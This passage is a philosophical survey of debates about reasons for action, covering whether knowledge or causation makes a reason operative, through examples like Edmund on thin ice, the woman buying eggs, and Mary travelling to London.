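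Cunningham's *Knowledgeably Responding to Reasons* attributes a more ambitious view to Hyman, that knowing a fact is being able to act for the reason that it is so. On this view, not knowing that the ice is thin means that Edmund is unable to be guided by that fact.

None of this answers Davidson's challenge, and Hornsby doesn't claim that it does. Suppose Edna knows that the ice in the middle is thin but keeps to the edge in order to talk to someone on the bank. Her knowledge makes it possible for her to keep to the edge because the ice is thin, but that isn't why she does it. The woman at the concert also knew about her boredom, her train and her promise, so we can't use Hornsby's condition to identify which of them made her leave. Hornsby acknowledges that she has to assume we already know what a reason explanation is. But she does show an easily missed way of being wrong about a reason.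 Edmund correctly believed that the ice was thin and acted on that belief, yet it is false that he kept to the edge because the ice was thin.

### Impostors and imitation gin

Critics accept what Hornsby says about Edmund but doubt that his lack of knowledge explains it. Their objection starts from a well-known puzzle about knowledge. A man is driving through countryside that, unknown to him, is full of façades built to look like barns. He happens to look at the only real barn and thinks, correctly, that it is a barn. Most philosophers say that he doesn't know this, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. But Dustin Locke argues that if the man turns off the road towards the barn, he can still be acting on the fact that there is a barn over there.

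Cunningham describes how Locke adapts the case to the skater. Edmund's house is full of aliens disguised as his mother, any of whom would have told him that the ice was safe. By chance he asks his real mother, who inspected the ice that morning, and she tells him that it is too thin. If the driver doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, Edmund doesn't know that the ice is thin. But it seems natural to say that he stays off the ice because it is thin. Locke therefore proposes the weaker condition that the fact must help to explain why the person believes it. The thin ice explains what Edmund's real mother told him, but it played no part in what Hornsby's deceitful friend said. Nick Hughes independently raised the same objection.

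Cunningham's first of several replies in defence of Hornsby is that it isn't clear that Edmund, in the alien story, is responding to the ice as a reason. A fact can make us do something without our acting on it as a reason, even if we would agree that it is a good one. For instance, nerves may stop a man from climbing a cliff, although he thinks that being nervous is a good reason not to climb. The comparison is not very convincing, because Edmund thinks about the ice and decides to stay off it, whereas the climber's nerves stop him without his deciding anything.

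Cunningham's second reply is stronger. Suppose Gordon is at a party where a dozen glasses stand in a row, all apparently full of gin and tonic. Only one really is, and Gordon happens to pick it up. Did he take a sip because the glass contained gin and tonic? He couldn't have told it from the others, and he would have reasoned the same way about any of them. Locke could say that this sort of luck doesn't prevent Gordon from acting on the fact. But then it is harder to explain why the same luck prevents Gordon from knowing the fact, as Locke's objection requires.

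Finally, Cunningham argues that Locke's condition rules out ordinary explanations. Billy packs a suitcase because he has a flight tomorrow. Tomorrow's flight can't explain why he believes today that he has one; he believes it because he remembers booking it. Billy also takes a bus to Main Street because all the coffee houses in town are there. He has worked this out from the ones he has seen, and the general fact doesn't explain how he came to believe it. Weakening Locke's condition further, so that a belief only has to rest on something that makes it probable, would let the original Edmund meet it, because what a normally reliable person tells us is probably true.

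A more promising option for Locke's defenders is to require that the fact and the belief have a common explanation when neither explains the other. Billy's booking explains both why he has a flight and why he thinks so, but nothing similar connects the friend's remark with the state of the ice. If this is right, acting on a fact requires a non-accidental connection with it, and it remains open whether only knowledge provides one. Impostors and imitation gin are rare, so nearly all actual explanations meet both conditions or neither.

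### When the ice is thick

In a simpler variant of the story, the ice is not thin. An onlooker in Drake's (2017) *The (Ir)relevance of Truth to Rationality* asks Edmund why he is keeping to the edge, and Edmund says that the ice in the middle is thin. The onlooker later tries the middle and finds it solid. Drake, whose dissertation Jonathan Dancy supervised, thinks it is still natural to say that Edmund's reason was that the ice was thin. Learning that he was wrong about the ice does not make us wonder what his reason really was.

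But there is a simple argument against this:

1. Edmund's reason for keeping to the edge explains why he kept to the edge.
2. Only something that is so can explain anything.
3. The ice was not thin.
4. So his reason was not that the ice was thin.

The second step is hard to give up. As Drake remarks, a flying baseball can't explain a broken window if there was no flying baseball. Dancy nevertheless rejected this step in 2000, when he defended explanations like the one about Othello, because he wanted to avoid saying that the agent's reason was a state of the agent's mind. The thin ice itself, rather than anyone's belief about it, counts in favour of keeping to the edge. So if our reasons for acting were always mental states, Dancy argued, we could never act for the reasons that count in favour of what we do.

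Dancy also tried to find wordings that would not mislead anyone. Roessler cites Dancy's suggestion that, when someone mistakes petrol for gin, we should say his reason was that, as he believed, the bottle contained gin. We add "as he believed" so that no one assumes it did. By 2014 Dancy had moved to his present view, on which the fact that Edmund acted for that reason explains his action.

Maria Alvarez rejects the assumption that the reason someone acts on must also be what explains the action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, she describes John, who punches Peter when he learns that Peter has betrayed him. The betrayal motivated John, but his knowledge of it can explain the punch. If John had been wrong, we could explain the punch by his belief, and the betrayal would have been only an apparent reason. Dancy had wanted to keep the motivating reason and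 the explanation together, but Alvarez points out that his later view also separates them, since the fact that Edmund acted for a reason is not the reason he acted for.

She also argues from the way people talk. Suppose someone says that Lisa's reason for going to a party is that James will be there, and then learns that James isn't coming. It would be odd to insist that this is still her reason, and more natural to say that she thinks James will be there. Drake has the opposite impression about the skater. Ordinary usage probably doesn't settle the matter, and the two sides may mean somewhat different things by "reason".

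Constantine Sandis (2019) argues in *Are Reasons Like Shampoo?* that there is no single concept of a reason for action. Philosophers have used the phrase for the considerations we act on, for what motivates us and for what explains our behaviour, among other things. If these are different, we can say that Edmund acted on the consideration that the ice was thin and still deny that it explains anything. Drake distinguishes between being an explanation and contributing to one, and thinks that a falsehood can do the second. If a driver ends up in a river because his map showed a bridge that was never built, we have to mention the bridge to explain the accident, but the explanation is that the map showed one. Edmund's thin ice seems to contribute in the same way, because we have to mention it to say what he believed.

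All of these philosophers can therefore accept that an explanation may be true even if the belief it cites is false, as when the woman left the concert because she thought her last train went at ten. In Hornsby's example, Sam is going to Beech Street to meet Ann at a café, because Ann mistakenly told him that the café was there. "Sam is going to Beech Street because he believes that the café is there" is true as long as he is going, he does believe it, and he is going because he believes it, wherever the café actually is. A passer-by who has no idea where the café is can give this explanation, and so can Ann, who now knows that Sam is wrong.

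## The woman buying eggs: true explanations without causes

Sam could also have explained his walk without mentioning his beliefs. If the passer-by had asked why he was going to Beech Street, he might have said, "I'm meeting Ann." This explains one thing he is doing by citing a larger thing he is doing. Some philosophers think that reasons for action are always larger actions of this kind, and that they explain what we do without causing it.

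Fritts uses this idea to answer Davidson's challenge. In her example, a woman buys eggs. She is making omelettes for dinner, planning an Easter egg hunt, and writing a philosophy paper that requires an experiment with eggs. She knows that buying eggs now would help with all three, so she has three candidate reasons. But she could do the experiment on any day of her career, and she may not be thinking of the egg hunt. Suppose she is buying the eggs only for the omelettes. Something must make this true, and Fritts thinks it need not be a cause.

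### Larger actions

The idea that reasons are larger actions comes from Michael Thompson and Eric Wiland. Thompson calls explanations like Sam's "naive", because they don't mention beliefs or desires. In Wiland's example, someone reading a book says she is reading it because she is learning about reasons. Anscombe's man at the pump answers in the same way. Thompson doesn't object when people say "because I want to make omelettes", but he regards it as a variant of "because I'm making omelettes", not a deeper explanation.

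Fritts adds that people often have a desire without a matching reason, or the reverse. A man who is trying to gain weight may want to skip dinner without seeing this as any reason to skip it. A woman may book a root canal as part of looking after her teeth, although she isn't aware of wanting to do either. The dentist example isn't much of a problem for Davidson, since his "favourable attitude" covers principles as well as urges, and a woman with no such attitude towards her teeth would hardly be looking after them.

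It is less clear what we mean when we say that the woman in the shop is making omelettes. She has no eggs yet, and she may never make any omelettes. Fritts compares her with Anaya, who is building a house. The walls lean, the roof has holes, there are no doors or windows, and Anaya ends up with a very large wooden crate. While she worked, it was true that she was building a house and false that she was building a crate. What she was doing depended on the kind of thing she was working to produce, not on the result. This seems right, but it is natural to add that she was building a house because she intended to. If so, the larger action depends on a state of mind, and a causalist can ask whether that state caused her to pick up the hammer.

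If every reason is a larger action, we can ask for the reason for that action too. Fritts considers whether the series of reasons could go on forever, run in a circle, or end in activities that are their own reasons, such as living a good life. She prefers the last option. She also accepts Anscombe's point that people sometimes act for no particular reason, so she does not have to find a larger action behind every small one.

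### Pegs, holes and omelettes

To show how a larger action explains a smaller one, Fritts uses a practical syllogism, as von Wright did in 1971:

The woman is making omelettes for dinner.

Omelettes need eggs.

She buys eggs.

The last line stands for the buying itself. Other philosophers have thought that practical reasoning ends in a judgement, such as "I should buy eggs", or in an intention to buy them. The woman could reach either and still leave the shop without eggs. If the conclusion is the act, she has not drawn it until she buys the eggs. Fritts concedes that the three lines are not a syllogism in the logician's sense, since the first two do not entail the third.

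Wiland says that the larger action explains the smaller one by putting it in context. Fritts objects that a false context can make sense of an action as well as a true one can. She turns to structural explanation, in which we explain what something does by its structure. Her examples include Hilary Putnam's square peg, which will not go into a round hole. As long as the peg and the board are rigid, their shapes and sizes explain this, and we don't need to know what they are made of or who pushed. Another example, from Philippe Huneman, is two ice-cream sellers who end up side by side in the middle of a beach. Neither would gain by moving, so their positions relative to each other and to the customers explain why they stay there, whatever routes they took. Fritts thinks the syllogism similarly explains the purchase, whatever the physical details are, provided the woman is making omelettes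 and needs eggs for them.

But the peg cannot enter the hole, whereas the woman can forget the eggs. More importantly, we can write a syllogism with the same structure about her paper. She is writing it, it needs eggs, and she buys eggs. Every line is true, yet the paper is not why she is in the shop. Von Wright's syllogisms about the party had the same defect. Fritts recognises this and says only one of the woman's syllogisms represents the actual structure of her agency, because buying the eggs is part of making omelettes and not part of writing the paper. That claim can be true or false. But until we know what makes the purchase part of one activity and not another, "part of" means little more than "for the sake of".

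### If her partner cancelled dinner

Fritts answers that it depends on what the woman would say and do in various circumstances. If someone asked why she was buying eggs, she would say that she was making omelettes. If her partner phoned to say he no longer wanted them, she might put the eggs back. If someone asked about her experiment, she might say that she really ought to get round to it this year. None of these claims, which philosophers call counterfactual conditionals, mentions a cause, and they can all be true even if nobody asks or phones. They also do not depend on how anyone has interpreted her shopping, so if they make the explanation true, it could be true in the thick sense without being causal.

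The conditionals need some care, because the woman might not tell the truth to someone she distrusts, or she might be embarrassed about the neglected paper. Fritts says we can allow for this by adjusting the imagined situation, for example by having a trusted friend ask. The woman also has to know that dinner is off. If her partner changed his mind and did not phone, she would buy the eggs anyway. According to *Reason explanations and counterfactuals*, we work out what people would do by simulating them, which guarantees that the person we imagine is aware of the change. The paper concludes that reason explanations are implicitly psychological, which is awkward for a view meant to explain actions by other actions and not by states of mind.

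Fritts also considers a case with a backup reason. The woman sincerely says that she is going to an egg stand because she is making omelettes, but she is in fact going because she is attracted to the seller. Had she known that the seller would be away, she would have gone anyway, for the omelettes. The test therefore seems to show, wrongly, that seeing the seller was not her reason. Fritts replies that the omelettes would become operative only if something else changed besides the seller's absence. If the seller's absence is the only change, she says, the omelettes remain a merely candidate reason and the woman stays at home.

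Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* offers a version of the case that is harder to answer. A shopper goes to the supermarket because avocados are 30 per cent off on Thursdays. He is also running out of yoghurt, which would have been reason enough to go, but he never thinks of it. If the supermarket had cancelled the discount, he would have gone through his usual checklist, noticed the yoghurt and gone anyway. We can't dismiss the extra change as our own addition to the story, because he always consults the checklist when he is unsure whether to go. So he would have gone without the discount, although the discount was his reason.

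Fritts could appeal to her other conditionals. If someone had asked the shopper why he was going, he would have said "for the avocados", and he would have been right. But when the woman at the egg stand answers the same question, she is wrong. We therefore need to know when to rely on what a person would say. We can't answer "when she is not mistaken about her reason", because that assumes what we were trying to explain.

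The man at the gym, who would have gone anyway to avoid his brother-in-law, raised a similar problem for causalists who rely on what would have happened otherwise. Davidson can avoid it by appealing to what actually caused the action, even if the person had other reasons that would have led to the same action. Fritts needs a fact about the actual shopping trip that plays the same role, and the conditionals do not provide one.

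### Showing a reason and making it operative

Sarah Paul raised a different objection in a 2013 talk, which Fritts discusses. Even if the conditionals always gave the right answer, they might show that the woman was buying eggs for omelettes without making it true, much as a thermometer shows that someone has a fever. We expect her to mention omelettes if we ask, and also to put the eggs back if her partner phones. Paul thinks we expect this combination rather than some other because we assume that a single causal process would lead to both. If so, that process connects her reason with her action.

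Fritts agrees that we use our knowledge of causes to predict what people would do, but denies that this means causes make the conditionals true. She cites Robert Stalnaker, who held that "If her partner phoned, she would put the eggs back" is true if she puts them back in the nearest possible world in which he phones. A possible world is a way that everything might have been, and for Stalnaker the context in which we say the conditional determines which world is nearest. David Lewis judged nearness by how far a world departs from the actual laws of nature and facts, but neither account relies on causal laws.

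This doesn't fully answer Paul. Stalnaker can tell us what "a wine glass would break if it fell on a stone floor" means without mentioning the glass's structure, but the glass would break because of its structure. Paul can similarly ask what about the woman makes it true that she would put the eggs back. Fritts also can't easily rely on Lewis, because Lewis analysed causation itself in terms of counterfactual conditionals. As Capraru points out, people generally would not act as they do without the reasons they have, so on a theory like Lewis's it is hard to deny that reasons are causes.

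Bradford Skow similarly argues that an explanation of an event is at least partly causal if it concerns what it would have taken for something else to happen instead. Fritts replies that most causalists, including Davidson, think of causes as producing their effects, not merely making a difference to them. She can consistently say that the omelettes made a difference to what the woman did without producing it. But a causalist who thinks causes are difference-makers could then accept most of what she says.

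In *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, Skow also distinguishes the reasons why an event occurred, which he takes to be its causes, from the reasons why those causes count as reasons. This suggests another way to understand the syllogism. Perhaps something about the woman's plans for dinner caused her to buy eggs, and the fact that omelettes need eggs explains why those plans were a reason to buy eggs and not mushrooms. The structure would then be part of the explanation, alongside the cause.

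### Facts about aims

Scott Sehon also rejects causalism. He holds that it is simply a fact that the woman directed her shopping towards making omelettes, and he does not try to build her reason out of conditionals. Löhrer (2016) defends this view in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*. Philosophers call explanations that cite an agent's goal teleological. Kietzmann notes that Davidson's explanations also have this form, since they show how an action promotes one of the agent's ends. But Sehon thinks we cannot reduce facts about a person's aims to facts about causes. Facts about aims also support conditionals. For example, if dinner had required mushrooms, the woman would have bought them, other things being equal. Fritts rejects Sehon's facts as mysterious, but they let him answer the question that Paul put to her, because he can say that the woman's aim makes the conditionals true.

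Sehon says that to discover a person's aim, we should look for the goal her behaviour was best suited to achieve and the most valuable goal it could have served, given everything else we believe about her. Löhrer adds that the explanation should be simple and not require us to revise our whole picture of the person. He imagines Sally, who presses a key on her laptop and deletes a philosophy paper she is about to submit. Pressing the key was an excellent way to delete the file. But if she meant to delete it, she was being far less rational than usual, so it makes more sense to suppose she thought the key would save it.

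These rules could mislead us about the eggs. The woman's paper may matter more to her than one dinner, but she is still buying the eggs for dinner. Capraru similarly complains that philosophers who say an action is explained by the reason that makes most sense of it leave little room for people who procrastinate or drink too much against their own better judgement. Sehon's best reply is that we use the rules to find out what a person's aim is, but her aim is a further fact, and we can get it wrong even when we follow the rules.

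Sehon argues that we can't reduce aims to causes because goal-directed actions have no common description in the terms of physical science. A woman buying eggs and a man mowing a lawn may have nothing physical in common that makes both of them purposeful. Capraru answers that the same is true of biological adaptations. Physics will probably never give a general description of natural selection, but biologists do not conclude that adaptation has no causal explanation. Cognitive science might also provide a common causal explanation of goal-directed actions. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, objects instead that many everyday explanations of behaviour are causal in a different sense from those of physical science, so they could be causal without being reducible to physical science.

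Alfred Mele defends a causal account of aims. He proposes that someone acts in order to achieve a goal if and only if her desire for the goal, and her belief that the action will satisfy that desire, cause the action. He argues against Sehon with the example of Al, who has two reasons to mow his lawn this morning. The time suits his plans for the week, and mowing then would get back at his neighbour, who recently woke him by mowing at the crack of dawn. Al mows for only one of these reasons, and Mele asks what makes it true that he mows for that reason and not the other.

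If Al mowed the lawn for revenge, Sehon can say that Al directed his mowing towards revenge. Löhrer thinks this is as good as Mele's answer that the desire for revenge caused the mowing. Nobody can observe the causal chain in Al's brain, so to find out his purpose, a causalist would have to ask the same questions as Sehon, such as whether Al would have mown the lawn if his neighbour had been away. Löhrer therefore regards the dispute as a stalemate.

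Sehon's answer, "he directed his mowing towards revenge", is very close to "he mowed for revenge", the claim we wanted to understand. The causalist's answer, "his desire for revenge caused him to mow", adds something, and it appeals to causation, which we already need to explain fires and floods. Löhrer grants that causalism is more economical in this respect. But causalists must also say that the desire caused the action in the right way. Davidson's climber is no problem for Sehon, because the climber did not direct the slipping of his hand towards anything.

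Mele tries to handle such cases by imagining agents whose brains block any movement that nervousness would produce. These agents could never let go of a rope as the climber did. Löhrer objects that this rules out too much, since a person sitting an exam may do her best work only because wanting to do well has made her nervous. Causalists therefore leave "in the right way" unexplained, just as Sehon leaves "directed towards" unexplained. Sehon meets Davidson's challenge if it requires him only to state a difference between operative and candidate reasons. If he must also explain that difference in other terms, he has restated the problem, and Davidson has solved only part of it.

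### A new challenge

Capraru, a causalist, thinks that Davidson's opponents have met his challenge and finds Carl Ginet's answer the most promising. Amelie travels to Chicago, where she could meet Carol or Steve. According to Ginet, she is going in order to meet Carol if, while she travels, she intends to meet Carol by doing so. This intention need not cause the journey. Ginet's answer identifies the right reason without relying on Sehon's basic facts about aims. A causalist might still ask what connects the intention to the journey if it has no effect on where Amelie goes.

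Capraru asks more generally why people so often do what they have reason to do. We would expect this if reasons cause actions, but if they don't, it looks like an enormous coincidence that the woman making omelettes reliably ends up with eggs.

Thompson and Wiland could reply that this is partly a matter of what "making omelettes" means, since someone who never took any of the necessary steps would not count as making them. But this does not explain how the woman's movements around the shop come to be the ones her dinner requires. George Wilson, whose view is close to Sehon's, calls it a fundamental fact that people do not even try to act unless they have some objective. Capraru replies that rational behaviour has ordinary explanations. For example, a man who has slept badly eats a large pie he was saving for his guests, and after a good night's sleep he eats sensibly again.

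Fritts can avoid the coincidence, because she does not deny that actions have causes. She says we can sometimes give a non-causal explanation of an event even when a complete causal account is available. So she could accept that causes bring the woman's movements into line with her plans, while denying that we cite those causes when we give her reason. But Capraru asks anyone who takes this position why, if something other than causation makes a reason operative, we find it exactly where reasons cause actions. The simplest answer is that causation makes the reason operative.

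### Causes in the background

Mark Risjord thinks Davidson conflated the claim that reasons are causes with the claim that they causally explain actions. Risjord accepts that the first may be true but rejects the second. *Three grades of normative involvement* (2005) describes a traditional worry behind such disputes. Reasons can be good or bad, but a purely factual account of what happened leaves out whether they were good or bad, so a reason's merits do not seem to be among the causes. If a reason explains an action by showing what was sensible about it, Risjord can say that the explanation is not causal even if the reason was also a cause.

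The causalists whom Alvarez describes hold nearly the opposite view, that the explanation is causal but the reason is not a cause. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, argues that followers of Davidson and of Wittgenstein could both accept this, and White (2024), in *Action Explanation*, defends a similar view.

O'Brien (2018), in *Action explanation and its presuppositions*, supports Risjord's conclusion by examining what people presuppose when they ask for and give reasons. A presupposition is something that a question or answer takes for granted without being about it. A man who asks his friend which train she caught presupposes that she caught one. O'Brien argues that when people explain an action by showing that it was rational, they merely presuppose that the agent's states of mind had a causal role. If reason explanation were a kind of causal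 explanation, that role would have to be part of the explanation.

This seems right about many conversations. If the woman comes home with three dozen eggs and her partner asks why, he probably wants to know what anyone would do with so many. She can satisfy him by saying that eight people are coming to dinner. Neither of them is wondering whether her plans affected what she bought. Fritts similarly says that we ask "Why did you sneeze?" to learn what caused the sneeze, whereas we usually ask about an action to learn what made it the thing to do.

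But if the woman and her partner presuppose only that some state of mind caused her to buy the eggs, their presupposition is true whether she bought them for dinner or for her paper, so it doesn't tell us which reason she acted on. If they presuppose that the reason she gives is the one that moved her, that does distinguish the omelettes from the paper as her reason, but in the way Davidson does. An answer that cited the paper would then fail because it presupposed something false.

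Suppose her partner already knows about the omelettes, the egg hunt and the paper, and asks which of them she bought the eggs for. He can see that each would have made the purchase sensible, so she can't answer by pointing out that it was sensible. He is asking about the connection between reason and purchase, which they would normally take for granted.

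## The traveller to London: giving a reason without reporting one

If a stranger in the shop asks the woman with the eggs why she is buying so many, and she says, "Because I'm making omelettes," she seems to be telling him what connects her purchase with a reason. Freitag denies that people do this when they give a reason for what they are doing or are about to do. In his main example, someone asks Mary why she is going to London, and she replies, "I go to London because John is there."

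On the usual view, which Freitag calls the assertion view, Mary asserts a relation between John's whereabouts and her trip. Philosophers variously say that his being there explains the trip, motivates it or counts in its favour. Arthur Collins, for example, discusses a man who takes the ferry because the bridge is closed. As Freitag reads him, Collins thinks the man is offering a hypothesis about his own behaviour.

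Many who hold the assertion view argue that Mary's reason is the fact about John, since she mentions John and not her own mind. Freitag wants to block this argument because he agrees with Davidson that reasons are states of mind. But if he is right about what Mary is doing, it also follows that she has not given an explanation of her trip that could be true or false.

### Giving up an explanation and giving up a plan

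Freitag compares Mary's answer with one that is clearly an explanation. Suppose that after a lecture on the brain she says, "I go to London because my XYZ-neurons have fired." This sentence has the same grammar as the one about John, but Freitag thinks we can tell them apart by what Mary does when she changes her mind.

1. Someone who asserts that one thing explains another must believe that both are so.
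2. If she learns that the first is not so, she gives up the explanation. She still believes the second, and may look for another explanation of it.
3. When Mary learns that the lecturer was wrong and her neurons did not fire, she does just this. She still intends to go to London, and wonders what else might explain it.
4. When Mary learns that John is not in London, she gives up her intention to go.
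5. So when she said "because John is there", she was not asserting an explanation.

To fill in the fourth step, Freitag supposes that Mary heard about John from Julie, who thought she had seen him on Piccadilly. In fact Julie saw Jim, who looks just like him. Freitag also assumes that Mary has no other sufficient reason to go. It would then be very odd if she learned of Julie's mistake and went on packing, wondering whether she was going because of her friend Joan. We expect her to unpack. If another friend, who can tell the two men apart, then says that John is in London after all, she will start packing again.

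The same contrast appears when Mary becomes less sure without changing her mind completely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that seeing John is worth 100 to her, that the trip costs her 40 in money and trouble, and that it is worth nothing to her if he isn't there. The expected value of going is then

(her confidence that John is there × 100) − 40.

If she is 90 per cent sure, this comes to 50. If she hears that John has a double and her confidence falls to 50 per cent, it comes to 10. She would still go, but not if a more expensive ticket added 20 to the cost, which would not have stopped her when she was 90 per cent sure. At 30 per cent the value is −10 and she stays at home. If the lecturer became less sure about her neurons, Mary would lose confidence in his explanation, but the trip would be worth just as much to her.

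These examples show that Mary's intention depends on her belief about John, but it is less clear that they show what she was asserting. Suppose a man says, "I'm blushing because everyone is looking at me", and then notices that nobody is. He may well stop blushing, because his belief had been producing the blush. He doesn't go on blushing and look for another explanation, yet he was surely offering an explanation when he spoke.

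Freitag could answer that the blush merely happens to fade, whereas Mary would be irrational if she kept her plan. This is a real difference, but Mary would have had to give up her plan even if she had never spoken about it. The rule that she should unpack applies to her intention and her belief, and it doesn't settle whether her answer also reported how the two were connected.

Freitag's second argument is from words like "probably". Mary can say, "Probably I go to London because my neurons fired", but "Probably I go to London because John is there" would make her sound like a spectator of her own behaviour. Freitag accepts that people are occasionally in this position. A woman might find herself on the way to London and have to work out why. She would then be proposing an explanation, but Mary is not in that position.

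But "probably" also sounds wrong when we have no doubts. "My name is Mary" is an ordinary assertion, yet "Probably my name is Mary" sounds just as strange. If people usually know why they are doing something without investigating, as Anscombe thought, we would expect them not to say "probably", whether or not they are asserting anything. Freitag's arguments therefore show that his view is possible, but they do not rule out the assertion view.

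### An intention, a belief and a "because"

His own proposal starts from the idea that we do two things when we make an assertion. If Mary says "John is in London", she asserts something about John, and she also expresses her belief that he is there. She doesn't say that she has this belief. Similarly, when she says "I'll go to London", she expresses an intention to go. (Freitag assumes that she isn't making a prediction about herself.)

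When Mary gives her reason, she expresses an intention and a belief and joins them with "because". Freitag thinks that "because" here connects these two states of mind, and that Mary uses it to express that her intention rests on her belief. If she were explaining her trip instead, "because" would combine two facts into one larger claim, and she would express a single belief in that claim. We use "because" in a somewhat similar way to Mary when we say, "She's at home, because her lights are on." The lights are our grounds for thinking she is at home, not an explanation of why she is there.

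Mary doesn't need to have any opinion about how her intention and belief are related. Freitag compares her to someone who can build a supporting wall without knowing the laws of statics. Mary also doesn't need the word "because". She would have given the same reason by answering only "John is there".

On this account, Mary may be wrong about where John is, and she may fail to go to London, but she has made no claim about what connects his being there with her going. Freitag says that even if John is in Paris, her reason-giving still stands, because her intention is still based on the belief that he is in London.

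Freitag does not deny that Mary's intention rests on her belief, and he allows that other people can be right or wrong when they say it does. He differs greatly here from von Wright, who thought there was no such connection until somebody understood the action. Freitag's view is about what Mary is doing when she speaks, and it leaves open what it takes for an intention to rest on a belief. If Mary believes that both John and Joan are in London and would like to see either, Davidson's challenge returns, and Freitag could accept Davidson's answer that one of these beliefs, together with the matching desire, caused her intention. The revision test would not settle which belief it was, since she might keep her plan after losing the belief she had been acting on, just as the shopper would have gone for yoghurt if there had been no discount on avocados.

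### Marty's explanation

Someone called Marty now says, "Mary goes to London because John is there." Freitag agrees that Marty is asserting an explanation. If Marty stopped believing that John was there, he would give up the explanation, but he has no plan of his own to abandon. Only Mary can base her intention on her belief or express that belief by saying where John is, while Marty can only report that she does so.

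But Freitag denies that Marty's sentence tells us Mary's reason, and he describes four ways in which it could be true:

- Julie sees John in London and tells Mary, who goes because she wants to see him.
- Julie tells Mary that John is there, but Mary doesn't care about John. Knowing this, John gets Julie to convince her that Joan is there too, and Mary goes to see Joan.
- John gets Julie to conceal that he is there and to convince Mary that Joan is. Mary again goes to see Joan.
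- John, a scientific genius, takes control of Mary's neurons once he is back in London and makes her form the intention to go where he is.

In every case, Mary would not be going if John were not in London, and his presence sets off the events that lead to her trip. But she is going in order to see him only in the first case, and in the last she has no reason at all. In the right conversation, listeners would take Marty to mean the first case, but Freitag thinks they infer this from the context and that it is not part of the sentence's meaning. To state Mary's reason outright, Marty should say, "Mary goes to London because she believes that John is there."

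This advice is not quite enough. Suppose that in the last case Mary also believes that John is in London, and the machine detects this belief and fires her neurons in response. She then goes because she believes that John is there, but she still has no reason for going, much as Davidson's climber had no intention of letting go. So even the sentence Freitag recommends has to be understood as giving her reason.

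John's trick with Julie helps to explain Mary's trip but isn't her reason for it. Similarly, being a dutiful daughter helped to explain Jess's visit to the hospital but wasn't her reason for going. Knobe and Malle say that such factors belong to the causal history of a reason. But they think "because he broke the window" gives a mother's reason for punishing her son, whereas Freitag would say that it only suggests one.

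Freitag treats past-tense explanations the same way he treats Marty's. If Mary says after her trip, "I went to London because John was there", she is reporting an explanation. He doesn't argue for this at length, but it fits his account, because Mary no longer has the intention and so cannot express it. The woman who wonders on the train home why she left the concert is therefore looking for something that can be true or false, and so is the man who, in June, changes his story about a promise he kept in January.

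This makes it hard to use Freitag's view to show that there is no truth about such matters. Suppose that on the train to London Mary says she is going because John is there, and a week later she says she went because she believed he was there. If her later report is false, that is because of what her intention was based on when she was on the train. That fact already existed when she first spoke, even if she was not asserting anything about it.

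### "If", "that's not why" and lies

Mary might also say to herself, "If I am going because John is there, I ought to ring him first." In the "if" clause, she expresses neither an intention to go nor a belief about John, so the expressive account can't apply to it as it stands. Freitag does not discuss this case. He does say that people can use the same words to propose an explanation, and he could claim that they do so after "if".

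There are two difficulties with this reply. By Freitag's own account, the words used as an explanation would be true if John had lured Mary to London by lying about Joan. But Mary is not asking herself whether John has tricked her. She means "if John is my reason for going". The other difficulty is that she could reason like this:

I am going because John is there.

If I am going because John is there, I ought to ring him.

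So I ought to ring him.

This looks like a good argument, but if "because" joins two states of mind in the first line and two facts in the second, the argument may use the word in two senses and so be invalid. This is the Frege–Geach problem, which arises for many views on which a sentence expresses an attitude instead of describing something.

Comparing Mary's answer to a promise doesn't solve the problem. Someone who says "I promise to come" is making a promise, not describing one, yet she can still reason, "If I promise to come, I have to come." This works because saying "I promise" makes it true that she promises. However, Mary's intention doesn't become based on her belief about John just because she says it is. A defender of Freitag would do better to admit that when Mary reasons in this way, she is reporting her reason as well as giving it. But then we can ask whether she was also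 reporting it when she first answered the question.

A listener who says "That's not why" is less of a problem. Suppose Julie tells Mary, "That's not why you're going. You're going to see Joan." If Mary has made no claim about why she is going, Julie may seem to have nothing to deny. Freitag doesn't consider this case, but he could point out that we can contradict people who haven't asserted anything. If a boy mutters "Sorry" and his sister says "No, you're not", she is denying that he has the attitude he expressed. Julie could likewise be denying that Mary's intention rests on the belief she expressed. If Mary answers "Yes, it is", they are then arguing about a claim that is true or false.

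Lies are a harder case. Freitag mentions that Mary may be using John as an excuse to meet Joan, but he sets this aside by assuming that she is sincere. He also notes that, as he uses the word, people can "express" a state of mind they do not have, so he can say that Mary is insincere when she expresses her intention as resting on her belief about John. But suppose John is in London, Mary knows it, and she does intend to go. Everything she has asserted is then true, and only the "because" is wrong. Most people would say she was lying about her reason, but she was not lying on the common definition, which is asserting something one believes to be false. Freitag would have to widen the definition to include insincere expressions, as we perhaps already do when we call a promise a lie.

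If Mary is deceiving herself, she isn't even insincere. She thinks she is going to see John, and it would upset her to learn that she is going to see Joan. Freitag's paper does not discuss self-deception, and his assumption of sincerity does not exclude it. On his account, Mary has asserted nothing false and has not tried to mislead anyone, although her intention rests on a different belief from the one she expressed. We would naturally say that she is wrong about why she is going, but this credits her with an opinion about the connection between her belief and her intention, and Freitag thinks she can give a reason without having such an opinion.

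Sandis would describe this Mary differently. He accepts that repressed wishes can motivate what people do, but he calls it a "rookie mistake" to identify them with the person's reasons. On his view, John's being in London would really be Mary's reason for going, and her hidden wish to see Joan would explain why it seemed such a good reason to her. Julie could test this by telling Mary that John has left. If Mary unpacks, Sandis's description fits her. If she keeps packing and says she has been meaning to see an exhibition, John's being there seems to have had little influence on her decision, unless the exhibition was already one of her reasons.

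### Deliberating in Mary's place

Freitag discusses what the agent does when she gives a reason. O'Brien (2015), in *Beyond Psychologism and Anti-Psychologism*, makes an equally unusual proposal about how other people explain an action. She argues that to explain an action is to simulate the agent's deliberation, and that a simulation succeeds by reaching the same conclusion as the agent. To explain Mary's trip, Marty would imagine wanting to see John and believing that John was in London. He would then ask himself what to do, conclude that he should go there, and so see what Mary saw in going.

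The idea of simulation comes from a theory about how we understand each other in everyday life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, we can anticipate how someone will solve a problem by solving it ourselves and adjusting for differences such as her level of skill. We don't need a theory of how minds work if we can use our own mind as a model of hers.

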